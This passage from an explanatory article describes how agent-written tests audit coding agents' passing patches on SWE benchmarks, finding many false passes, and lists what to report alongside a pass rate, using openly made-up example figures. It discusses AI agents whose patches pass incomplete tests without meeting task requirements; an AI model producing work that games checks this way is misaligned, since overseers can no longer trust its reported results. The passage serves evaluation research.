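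In the full audit, an agent reads one passing patch at a time. It lists the task's requirements, looks for code that the existing tests never run, and writes a new test for each suspected fault. The test counts only if the reference solution passes it, the patch fails it, and a reviewing agent agrees that the task required the tested behaviour. The audit rejected 43.5% of passing runs on DeepSWE, even though the benchmark's developers carefully wrote its tests from scratch, compared with 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified.

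A cheaper version audits a few randomly chosen passing patches per task and then runs every confirmed test on all the other patches for that task. It found 72.4% of the faulty runs for about 15% of the money. But the full audit had rejected only about half of the runs that the cheaper version rejected. Yao and colleagues attribute this mainly to tasks that imply a requirement without stating it, so a team that rejected every patch that failed these tests could discard a lot of acceptable work. Both versions need a reference solution, which a user with an open issue doesn't have.

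Tests can be wrong as well as incomplete. *The Verification Horizon* describes an agent that reads a task, explores the project and judges whether the tests match the instructions. Measured against human labels, its best version had an F1 score of 81%, where 100% means no errors. It scored 91% when judging whether the instructions were clear. These scores seem high enough for the agent to choose which tasks a person should review, but not to replace that review.

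An audit is also useful only for a limited time. Once the team adds the new tests to the suite, the harness selects with them too, and the remaining false passes are the ones those tests miss. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed check stays effective as models improve, so developers have to keep improving the check along with the model.

### What to report with a pass rate

Someone who reads "86% of tasks passed" needs a few more facts to know what it means. With made-up figures for the mixed example, a report could state:

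- **Attempts:** up to ten per task, with 38% of tasks passing on the first attempt and 86% within ten.
- **Retries:** up to two reruns of a failed test on an unchanged patch, which 3% of the accepted patches needed.
- **Checks in the loop:** the linter and the project's unit tests, with their output visible to the agent.
- **Held-out results:** 70% of accepted patches passed 200 tests that had played no part in any earlier decision.
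- **Sampled precision:** reviewers judged 62 of 100 randomly chosen accepted patches correct, a margin of about 10 points either way.
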